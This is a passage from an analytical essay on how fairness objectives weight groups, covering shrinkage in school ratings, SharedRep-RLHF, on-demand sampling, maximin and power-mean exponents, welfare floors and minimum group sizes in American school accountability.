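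Stabilization had little effect on which schools the state identified. According to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, it lifted one group above the cutoff in 9 of the 193 schools originally identified. The group was white students in six schools and economically disadvantaged students in three. Most of the groups that moved had been very close to the cutoff.

In New Jersey the changes were larger. *Stabilizing School Performance Indicators in New Jersey* (Rosendahl, Gill and Starling, 2024) included groups as small as ten students. The Institute of Education Sciences (2024), which published the study, reports that 23% of the schools identified for poor overall performance would come off the list after stabilization, and a similar number of others would replace them. Among schools identified because of a particular group's results, 31% would come off, and a smaller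 number would replace them. One would expect a larger change in this second list because errors in small groups' results affect it more.

REL Mid-Atlantic, the regional research laboratory that carried out both studies, adjusted each New Jersey group's estimate towards the results of the same category of students in other schools and towards the group's own results in other years. The model assumes that a group's performance changes slowly and in a straight line, apart from a shift after the Covid-19 pandemic. It would therefore treat part of a sudden real decline in a small group as noise. The method also worked less well for absenteeism and graduation rates, where many schools score close to the limit of the scale.

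These studies are good evidence that stabilization makes ratings steadier, but weaker evidence that it picks the right schools, because nobody knows each group's true performance. Pulling small groups' scores towards an average, known as shrinkage, makes them less variable whether or not it makes them more accurate. The laboratory cites two earlier checks on whether shrinkage hides poor results in small groups. The check on hospital ratings found minimal harm. The other found no significant effect on the ratings of teachers with few students, but it covered only one school district.

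### Learning shared traits in preference training

A reward model is harder to shrink than an average, since it has many parameters and its group's preferences may differ in many ways. SharedRep-RLHF, the method that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, has a similar purpose. MaxMin-RLHF, which does poorly for small minorities, fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone. SharedRep-RLHF instead gives group u the reward

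r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B·w_u⟩,

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features describing answer y to prompt x. The matrix B has K columns, each representing a trait that people might care about, and everyone's comparisons help to fit it. Each group has only its own weights w_u, which are positive or zero and add up to one. A small group therefore no longer has to teach the system what a concise or a correct answer looks like, only how much it cares about each.

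The table gives the minority's average score under SharedRep-RLHF on the two simulated tasks described earlier, with the change from MaxMin-RLHF.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews | Change | Mathematics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.687 | +0.097 | 0.310 | +0.071 |
| 5% | 0.690 | +0.062 | 0.288 | +0.151 |
| 10% | 0.706 | +0.059 | 0.293 | +0.099 |
| 15% | not tested | | 0.277 | −0.040 |
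| 20% | 0.725 | +0.052 | 0.270 | −0.026 |

For minorities of 10% or less, the method closes about 35% to 55% of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and training on the true rewards. On mathematics, it does worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority supplies 15% of the data. One would expect the same of shrinkage, since borrowing from other groups helps less as a group's own data improve. But the minority's score on mathematics also falls as its share rises from 1% to 20%, which better learning of its preferences can't explain. Differences between training runs may be responsible.

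The experiments suit the method because both groups share a trait by design (a taste for short reviews in one task and for correct answers in the other). The method helps little when a minority cares about something nobody else values. The column of B for that trait has to be learned from the minority's few comparisons alone, and the fit favors traits that explain the majority's many comparisons.

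Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that is the same for every group and shrinks as the whole data set grows. The bound is too optimistic, because it would also apply to a group that had supplied no comparisons, and nobody could learn that group's weights. More data from other people can make B accurate, but the accuracy of w_u still depends on the group's own comparisons.

SharedRep-RLHF handles clones fairly well. It fits B to individual comparisons, so listing A as fifty groups doesn't give A's comparisons more influence over the shared traits. It also subtracts the same penalty for uncertainty from every group's score, however small the group. But the fifty sets of weights still contain some chance error, so the lowest of the fifty scores can be too low.

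### The cost of more data

Shrinkage matters less as samples grow, so a designer with money can buy more labels instead of relying on it. Matching B's precision takes 5,000 labels (one score from each person) in each of A's fifty fragments, or 250,000 in total. The fragments have 5,000 between them now, so the designer would have to buy another 245,000.

A looser target requires far fewer labels. If the designer can tolerate an average error of 0.1 in the lowest score, about 500 labels per fragment are enough, or 25,000 in total. Some real minorities are too small to supply thousands of labels, although interviewing every member would eliminate sampling error.

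Most of those labels would go to fragments that are plainly not the worst off. In the earlier example with one fragment at 4.8 and 49 clones at 5, the fragment at 4.8 came last in only about 42% of samples. The designer could interview 900 more people from each of the ten lowest-scoring fragments and rank those ten on the new answers alone. This takes 9,000 labels and ranks the fragment at 4.8 last about 87% of the time. Following up on the twenty lowest takes 18,000 labels and raises the figure to about 96%.

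The unshrunk scores are the better guide for choosing whom to follow up, because shrinkage can almost erase a small group's real shortfall. If a group is truly 0.3 below average, shrinkage leaves a shortfall of only 0.06. With 900 more labels and τ still at 0.05, the remaining shortfall rises to 0.21.

The same idea works during training. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can choose which group to sample next, and the goal is to find one model whose largest group loss is within ε of the best possible. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling*, gave algorithms that need far fewer examples than sampling every group equally.

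For k groups, let d measure how flexible the class of models is. Equal sampling needs roughly d·k/ε² examples, because it in effect pays for learning a good model separately in each group. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, showed that sampling on demand needs only about

(d + k)/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, and this matches the known lower limit. Roughly speaking, the learner pays the d/ε² for a good model once, then another 1/ε² per group to check how well the model serves it. If d is 1,000, going from two groups to 51 raises the requirement by about 5% with sampling on demand, against about 25-fold with equal sampling.

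Their algorithm works like group DRO, except that it also draws new examples from groups as their weights rise. It reuses old examples too, which accounts for much of the saving. Each clone adds another group to check, but doesn't require a new model.

The algorithm achieves this saving by producing a randomized model, a collection of models from which the system picks one at random for each prediction. Two people with identical records could therefore get different decisions, which might be acceptable for a film recommendation but hard to defend for a loan. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that requiring a single fixed model from the original class can raise the number of samples needed back to about d·k/ε².

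Sampling on demand also takes several rounds, and each round may mean a new survey. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, give an algorithm that uses close to the optimal number of examples in about √k rounds, again apart from logarithmic factors. For 51 groups, √k is about seven. When some model in the class is perfect for every group, they find that r rounds need about d·k^(c/r)/ε examples, where c is a constant, so even a few rounds can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

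Many designers can't collect new data at all. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on group DRO with convex losses came up earlier, also studied training with a fixed and unequal number of examples from each group. One of their methods guarantees group i an excess loss of order

(1/n_min + 1/√n_i) · ln m,

where m is the number of groups, n_i is the group's own number of examples and n_min is the smallest number in any group. Leaving out the logarithm and constants, B's guarantee is 0.014 when A is whole, 0.024 when A has fifty fragments and 0.114 when it has five hundred. The smallest group on the list limits the guarantee for everyone, because the method can take only as many training steps as that group has examples. A designer who has to work with fixed data can avoid this by merging the tiniest fragments for training while still reporting their results separately.

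## Choosing weights, exponents and minimum sizes

A designer can also change the formula that turns group scores into priorities. Many of the changes that limit the priority of clones also limit the priority of small groups that really are badly off, so we will test each formula on two cases.

In the clone case, A consists of fifty clones of 100 people each, B is undivided, and every group's true average is 5. In the minority case, 100 members of A have a true average of 4, while A's other 4,900 members and all of B average 5. The designer lists the minority, the rest of A, and B as three groups. A good formula would leave A with about half the weight in the clone case and give the minority far more weight than its 1% population share in the minority case.

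### How low to set the exponent

Population weights remove the advantage of counting. What remains depends on the exponent p of the power mean.

| Exponent p | A's share, clone case | Minority's share, minority case |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 1.6% |
| −9 | 50.5% | 8.6% |
| −19 | 52% | 47% |
| −49 | 62% | 99.9% |
| exact maximin | nearly 100% | 100% |

At p = −1, the minority gets little more than its population share. At p = −19 it gets almost half the weight, while the clones gain only two percentage points from chance error. A designer who wants the benefits of maximin can therefore get most of them here with a finite exponent. To give half the weight to a group with population share π and welfare u, when everyone else has welfare v, the designer sets

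1 − p = ln((1 − π)/π) / ln(v/u).

For the minority this gives p ≈ −19.6.

The result depends heavily on how the groups are divided and scored, though. If A splits into 500 clones of ten people, p = −19 gives A about 70% of the weight. A minority scoring 4.8 instead of 4 would get only about 2%. The zero of the welfare scale matters too. Adding five points to everybody's score cuts the minority's share at p = −19 from 47% to 8%, so a designer can't copy an exponent from a project with a different scale.

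### Limits on a whole constituency

If the designer knows which groups belong together, a cap can limit what A gains by any route. The objective becomes the largest value of

Σ q_g L_g

over all sets of weights q_g that add up to one and give no constituency more than κ in total. For κ = 60%, the worst-off group gets 60% of the weight and the worst-off group in any other constituency gets the remaining 40%. The clones then take 60%, compared with nearly 100% under plain maximin, and the minority also gets 60%.

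If the cap is the same for every constituency, A has an incentive to register as two. Making the cap proportional to population removes that incentive, but it can severely hurt a small minority that counts as its own constituency. With a cap of 1.2 times population share, a minority that makes up 1% of the population gets at most 1.2% of the weight, however badly off it is.

Another approach is to average within each constituency before comparing constituencies:

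U_c = Σ_{g in c} (n_g/n_c) · u_g.

Here n_g and n_c are the numbers of people in the group and in its constituency. Averaging cancels the effect of the split for every exponent, and it also hides the minority within the average. A's average is 4.98, so at p = −1 the minority gets about 1% of the weight.

The designer can instead take the minimum within each constituency and then combine the constituencies with p = −1. The minority gets 61%, because A's value in the comparison is 4. In the clone case, A's value is about 4.78 and A gets only 52%. But all of that 52% goes to one unlucky clone, so this formula protects B from chance error much better than it protects the rest of A.

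### Violations weighted by group size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, had the opposite worry, that a short list of groups hides unfair treatment. Suppose race and gender each take two values, equally common and unrelated, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so an audit by race or gender alone finds nothing wrong, although the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common fairness methods often passed tests on single attributes but treated groups defined by combinations of attributes unequally.

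Kearns and colleagues therefore check a very large collection of groups, but they multiply each group's violation by its size. For acceptance rates, the requirement is

(n_g/N) · |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

Here n_g/N is the group's share of the people. With γ = 0.005, the rate for a group with half the people may differ from the overall rate by up to one percentage point, and the rate for a group with 1% of the people by up to fifty. They acknowledge that this lets a designer ignore very small groups, but consider it necessary because nobody can estimate those groups' rates well. In return, the number of people needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes d, even though there are 2^d groups to check.

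They also count only groups defined by a fairly simple rule based on protected attributes. Without this limit, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of people it got wrong, which they compare to overfitting. In an experiment on crime data with 18 protected attributes, they trained classifiers that roughly equalized false positive rates across all groups definable by a weighted sum of the attributes and a cutoff.

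We can turn this into a priority rule by multiplying each group's share of the population by its shortfall from the overall average and helping the group with the largest product. In the minority case, the minority nearly always has the largest product. In the clone case, B comes first in about a third of samples, whereas under maximin it almost never does. Splitting A into k equal fragments multiplies each fragment's standard error by √k but divides its population share by k, so chance errors in small fragments count for less. The rule puts tiny groups at a disadvantage. A group of ten people with a true average of 4 would rarely get priority, because ordinary noise in the two large groups produces larger products.

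Weighting by size overcorrects for chance error. A group's shortfall measured in standard errors is proportional to √n_g, not n_g, so multiplying the shortfall by √n_g would make groups of all sizes equally likely to come last by chance. But B would then come last in only about one sample in 51. One of A's fragments would usually come last because there are so many of them, so A would regain the influence it lost when its small fragments were weighted by size.

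### The worst-off fraction of people

Some designers have no group labels. American lenders, for example, may ask loan applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination law, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out. A designer can instead minimize the average loss of whichever fraction α of people has the highest losses. In symbols this is the smallest value, over all cutoffs η, of

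η + (1/α) · average of max(ℓ_i − η, 0),

where ℓ_i is person i's loss. *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives an equivalent description, in which an adversary reweights the n people in the data to make the model look as bad as possible, but can't give anyone a weight above 1/(αn).

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) proves that any group containing at least a fraction α of the population has an average loss no higher than that of the worst-off α, because those people have the highest losses. This bound protects even groups that nobody has thought of. Nobody can gain by redrawing groups, because the formula doesn't use them.

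Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, tested a variant that gives extra weight to the largest losses. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then used the answers to simulate how many people would keep using it. For the minority dialect, the variant raised median satisfaction from 3.7 out of 5 under ordinary training to 4.0, and simulated retention from 70% to 85%. Users of the majority dialect lost only a little.

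In the clone case, A and B each make up half of the worst-off 1% of people, however finely A is divided. In the minority case, the minority makes up about 9% of them, nine times its population share, but most of the weight goes to unlucky or unhappy people outside it. The guarantee is also loose, because it only ensures that the minority's average is at least the average of the worst-off 1%, about 2.3.

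The main weakness is that the formula works on individual scores, which are much noisier than averages. Suppose a survey is less reliable for A's members, so that their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. A then supplies 76% of the worst-off 1%, although the two constituencies are equally well off. Duchi and colleagues show this problem in a simulation where 15% of people follow a different pattern from the rest. The outcomes of the other 85% are very noisy, so most of the people with the highest losses come from that majority, and training gives too little weight to the minority it was supposed to protect. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) warns that objectives based on the worst group can also favour groups with noisy labels.

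Their remedy is to average out the noise before finding the worst-off fraction, by replacing each person's loss with the expected loss of people who have the same features. If several annotators can label the same example, the designer can estimate that expectation directly. Otherwise the designer has to assume that similar people have similar expected losses, and the method's guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. With nine features, the guaranteed error shrinks at best as n^(−1/10), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. Duchi and colleagues found that the method did better than this in practice.

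Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it treats as a minority may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

### Welfare floors

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers an alternative to helping whoever is last. The designer maximizes average welfare but requires every person or group to stay above a floor:

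maximize Σ w_g u_g, subject to u_g ≥ b_g for every g.

Under the paper's assumptions, the solution maximizes an average with weights w_g + η_g, where the extra weight η_g is positive only for groups that would otherwise fall below their floor. Raising the floor until no policy can satisfy a higher one gives maximin. The paper tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary training would have left some of them worse off than a model that chose at random, and the floors prevented this. Higher floors reduced average welfare more, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

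A floor of 4.5 does well in both of our cases. The minority gets whatever extra weight it needs to reach 4.5, if some policy can achieve that. The clones get no extra weight, because the chance that any of the fifty scores below 4.5 is about one in 70,000.

With 500 clones of ten people, however, about 28 would fall below the floor by chance. The designer could act only when a group's score is at least three standard errors below the floor. This rule would nearly always exclude the tiny clones and still catch the minority of 100 in 98% of samples. But if a real minority at 4 had only ten members, the rule would catch it in only 8% of samples.

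### Minimum group sizes in American schools

The simplest way to protect against noisy small groups is to ignore groups below a minimum size. If A has 5,000 people in the sample and the minimum is 500, A can have at most ten entries, and its lowest clone will look only about 0.07 worse off than it is. American school ratings show what happens to people in groups below the minimum.

In 1999–2000, a Texas school could earn the rating "exemplary" only if 90% of its students were proficient, both overall and in every group that counted. An ethnic group counted if it had at least 30 students and made up 10% of the school, or if it had at least 200 students. Kane and Staiger looked at schools where Latino students counted only if they made up 10% of the school, and where African American students didn't count separately. Among these schools, 42% of those with 9% Latino students were exemplary,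 compared with less than 20% of those with 10%.

Chance error probably explains only part of this drop, because Latino students' average proficiency was well below 90% in many schools. The minimum only determined whether their results counted toward the rating. As in California, these students did no better in schools just above the minimum than in schools just below it.

A sharp threshold also gives schools a reason to stay under it, by recording students' race differently or by making sure some students are absent on test day. Kane and Staiger found some evidence of this for African American students in Texas, where schools clustered just below 10%. They found no such cluster for Latino students in Texas, or for either group in California.

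Current federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education § 6311*, doesn't require separate results for a group too small to give "statistically reliable information", and it lets each state choose the minimum size. In 2018, fourteen states used a minimum of 10 or less, 28 used 11 to 25, and eight used 30, according to *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018) by All4Ed, which campaigns for lower minimums. States still change their minimums. All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists 25 for Texas, but the Texas Education Agency's *2024 Federal Report Card* (2024) gives 10. *Complicating “Statistical Soundness”* (2025) found that states justified their choices by citing past practice and other states' rules as well as statistical advice.

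In Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light*, the economist Nora Gordon used data from 26,710 elementary schools to calculate how many students these minimums leave out. If a state looks at one grade in one year, a minimum of 10 leaves out 11% of Black third graders, a minimum of 20 leaves out 25%, and a minimum of 30 leaves out 39%. The next table shows the percentage of third graders left out at a minimum of 30 if the state combines data in different ways.

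| Group | One grade, one year | Three grades combined | Two years combined | Four disadvantaged ethnic groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 76% | 56% | 61% | 37% |
| Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 77% | 52% | 59% | 15% |

Combining grades or years works well for the larger groups but still leaves out most students in the two smallest. Combining ethnic groups includes most of those students, but the results no longer show which group is doing badly.

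Small changes in the minimum group size can have large effects. All4Ed reported in 2016 that when Mississippi lowered its minimum from 40 to 30, the number of schools responsible for the results of students with disabilities rose from 234 to 872. The minimum also affects which schools a state tries to improve. In *Why school accountability systems disproportionately identify middle schools’ SWD subgroups for TSI*, Forrow and Kelly (2020) studied two states that had flagged surprisingly many middle schools because of students with disabilities. These students did badly compared with other students at every level of schooling, but middle schools were more likely than the smaller elementary schools to have enough of them to reach the minimum and be counted.

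All4Ed cites a federal report to argue that a minimum of 10 students is statistically reliable. Gordon replies that the report was about publishing results without revealing students' identities, not about basing consequences on those results. The arithmetic supports Gordon. If half of a group's students are proficient, the standard error of the measured rate is 16 percentage points with 10 students and still 9 points with 30. No minimum in this range makes one year's results precise, so the choice is mainly about how many students to leave out.

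A gradual rule would avoid the jump at the threshold. Kane and Staiger suggest paying awards in proportion to the share of students whose groups met their targets. If a group with a tenth of the students missed its target, the award would then fall by about a tenth instead of disappearing entirely.

### The main options compared

Some of these rules choose a single group to help. For those, the table gives the average share over many samples.

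| Objective | A's share, clone case | Minority's share, minority case | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, p = −1 | 98% | 44% | Counting |
| Population weights, p = −1 | 50% | 1.6% | Little help for small minorities |
| Population weights, p = −19 | 52% | 47% | Chance error in very small groups |
| Exact maximin | nearly 100% | 100% | Chance error, choice of boundaries |
| Maximin, constituencies capped at 60% | 60% | 60% | A can register as two constituencies |
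| Average within constituencies, then p = −1 | 50% | 1.0% | Hides minorities |
| Minimum within constituencies, then p = −1 | 52% | 61% | Chance decides who in A benefits |
| Largest shortfall multiplied by size | 67% | nearly 100% | Ignores very small groups |
| Worst-off 1% of individuals | 50% | 9% | Noisy individual scores |
| Average with a floor of 4.5 | 50% | whatever it needs to reach 4.5 | Ignores shortfalls above the floor |
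| Minimum size of 500, then maximin | 50% | 1.7% | Hides minorities |

(The last row assumes that the designer merges undersized groups back into their constituency. Without that step, A's fifty clones would all disappear from the objective.)

Population weights with a low exponent do well here, and so does a floor. Neither requires knowing which groups belong together, and they are probably the best places for most designers to start. But the minority's shortfall in this example is ten standard errors, so it is easy to distinguish from chance. If the shortfall were only 0.2, the exponent of −19 would give the minority about 2% of the weight, and the floor would give it nothing extra.

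### Why a better formula can't solve the problem

Suppose a designer has scores for fifty groups of 100 people, and the lowest group average is 4.78. If all fifty groups had the same true average, the lowest measured average would be 4.78 or less about half the time. The same fifty scores could also come from a population in which one group's true average is 4.78. A formula that uses only group sizes and estimated averages has the same inputs in both situations, so it must help the lowest group in both or in neither.

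This applies to every objective in the table, and also to shrinkage, which reduces real priority along with false priority. The argument is weak for large shortfalls, since fifty clones would almost never produce a score of 4. It matters for gaps of up to about three or four standard errors, or 0.3 to 0.4 points in a group of 100.

Outside information can help distinguish the two situations, so designers with the same data but different outside information should act differently. Suppose a group of 100 scores 0.3 below the average, and its true shortfall is either 0.3 or zero. The score is 90 times as likely if the shortfall is real. If the designer had reason to think that one group in fifty had such a shortfall, the chance that this one does is about 65%. If only one in a thousand does, the chance is 8%. If the group's history of poor service already made a shortfall as likely as not, the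 chance is 99%.

Group sizes and averages also don't show how many distinct communities there are. Fifty equally well-off groups could be clones of one constituency or separate communities with different needs, so the designer needs other information to tell which groups share interests. Deliberate manipulation makes this harder. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that someone could create a high-loss group that looks just like a neglected minority, and they leave open whether any method can protect unknown groups and also resist such attacks.

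Retesting can show whether a shortfall is real, but not whether fifty communities should count as one.

### How much false priority to accept

A designer who can't get more information can detect more true shortfalls only by accepting a higher chance of helping some clone by mistake. With fifty groups of 100 people, accepting a 5% chance of that mistake gives a 47% chance of detecting a true shortfall of 0.3. Accepting a 20% chance raises detection to 65%, and accepting a 50% chance raises it to 79%.

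One argument for accepting more mistakes is that giving a clone priority by chance only shifts benefits among people at 5, while overlooking a real minority hurts people who were already worse off. If overlooking a real shortfall is ten times as bad as helping a clone, the designer should act whenever the chance that the shortfall is real exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Small minorities also stay small, so a designer who requires strong evidence will overlook the same people year after year.

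Neglect can also get worse by itself. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a system that people left when it served them badly. It began equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, each new model then served that group slightly worse, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from it remained. In such a system, a shortfall that starts by chance can become a real one, so acting early has some value even when the evidence is weak.

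The objection is that each mistake harms somebody, possibly the people the rule was meant to help, as with California's school awards. Kane and Staiger conclude that states might do better to drop separate targets for groups. They point out that North Carolina, which published results by group but set no group targets, also narrowed its racial gap in test scores.

Under maximin, false priority also goes mostly to the constituency with the most small groups, so tolerating it gives any constituency that can influence the list a reason to split. The ten-to-one comparison then fails, because it assumes that the number of clones doesn't depend on the designer's choice of rule.

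Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on the setting. A designer can reasonably tolerate many mistakes when helping a group requires few resources, as with collecting more data or having someone review a model's errors, and the groups can't choose their own boundaries. The designer should ask for stronger evidence when priority takes money or accuracy away from other people, or when a constituency can register as many groups as it likes.
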